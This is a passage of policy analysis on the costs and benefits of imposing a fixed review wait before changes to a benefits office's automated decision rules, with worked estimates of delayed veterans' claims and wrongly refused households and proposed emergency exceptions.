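This works less well when the steps are in different places. An office could put one part of a rule in the software's instructions, another in the routing of cases and a third in a supplier's contract, and someone would have to recognise that they belong together. The grants case has the same problem on a larger scale, because several agencies each adopt part of the policy. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the connection by looking at the combined effect on applicants than by checking each document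 separately.

### The cost of waiting

Delay harms people too. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had to wait 60 days before going from processing 3% of disability claims within 30 days to processing 30% that fast, about 89,000 claims could stay in the slow queue. Many of the veterans who filed them might wait around 100 days longer for a decision.

Urgent repairs are the strongest case against a fixed wait. If a fault in the benefits office's software wrongly refuses ten households a week, about 43 households would lose their benefit during a 30-day wait to fix it. The payslip rule caused about 1,700 households to lose theirs over 39 months. If a 30-day wait let reviewers stop one such rule, it would protect about as many households as it would harm by delaying 40 such repairs.

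That comparison changes if the office can find and correct mistakes quickly. If automated tests caught the payslip rule in three days and the office dropped it a month later, only about 47 households would lose their benefit. Preventing the rule would then do little more good than avoiding one delayed repair. A long wait therefore makes most sense where mistakes are slow to find or correct, or where a change would be hard to undo, such as letting the last experienced caseworkers leave.

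Exceptions can reduce the harm without giving up review. An office could return to the last reviewed version of its instructions without waiting, as long as that version still works. Other urgent repairs could start at once and expire after 14 days unless a reviewer approved them. An office might abuse this by declaring an emergency every fortnight, so a second request for the same repair should go through the ordinary review.
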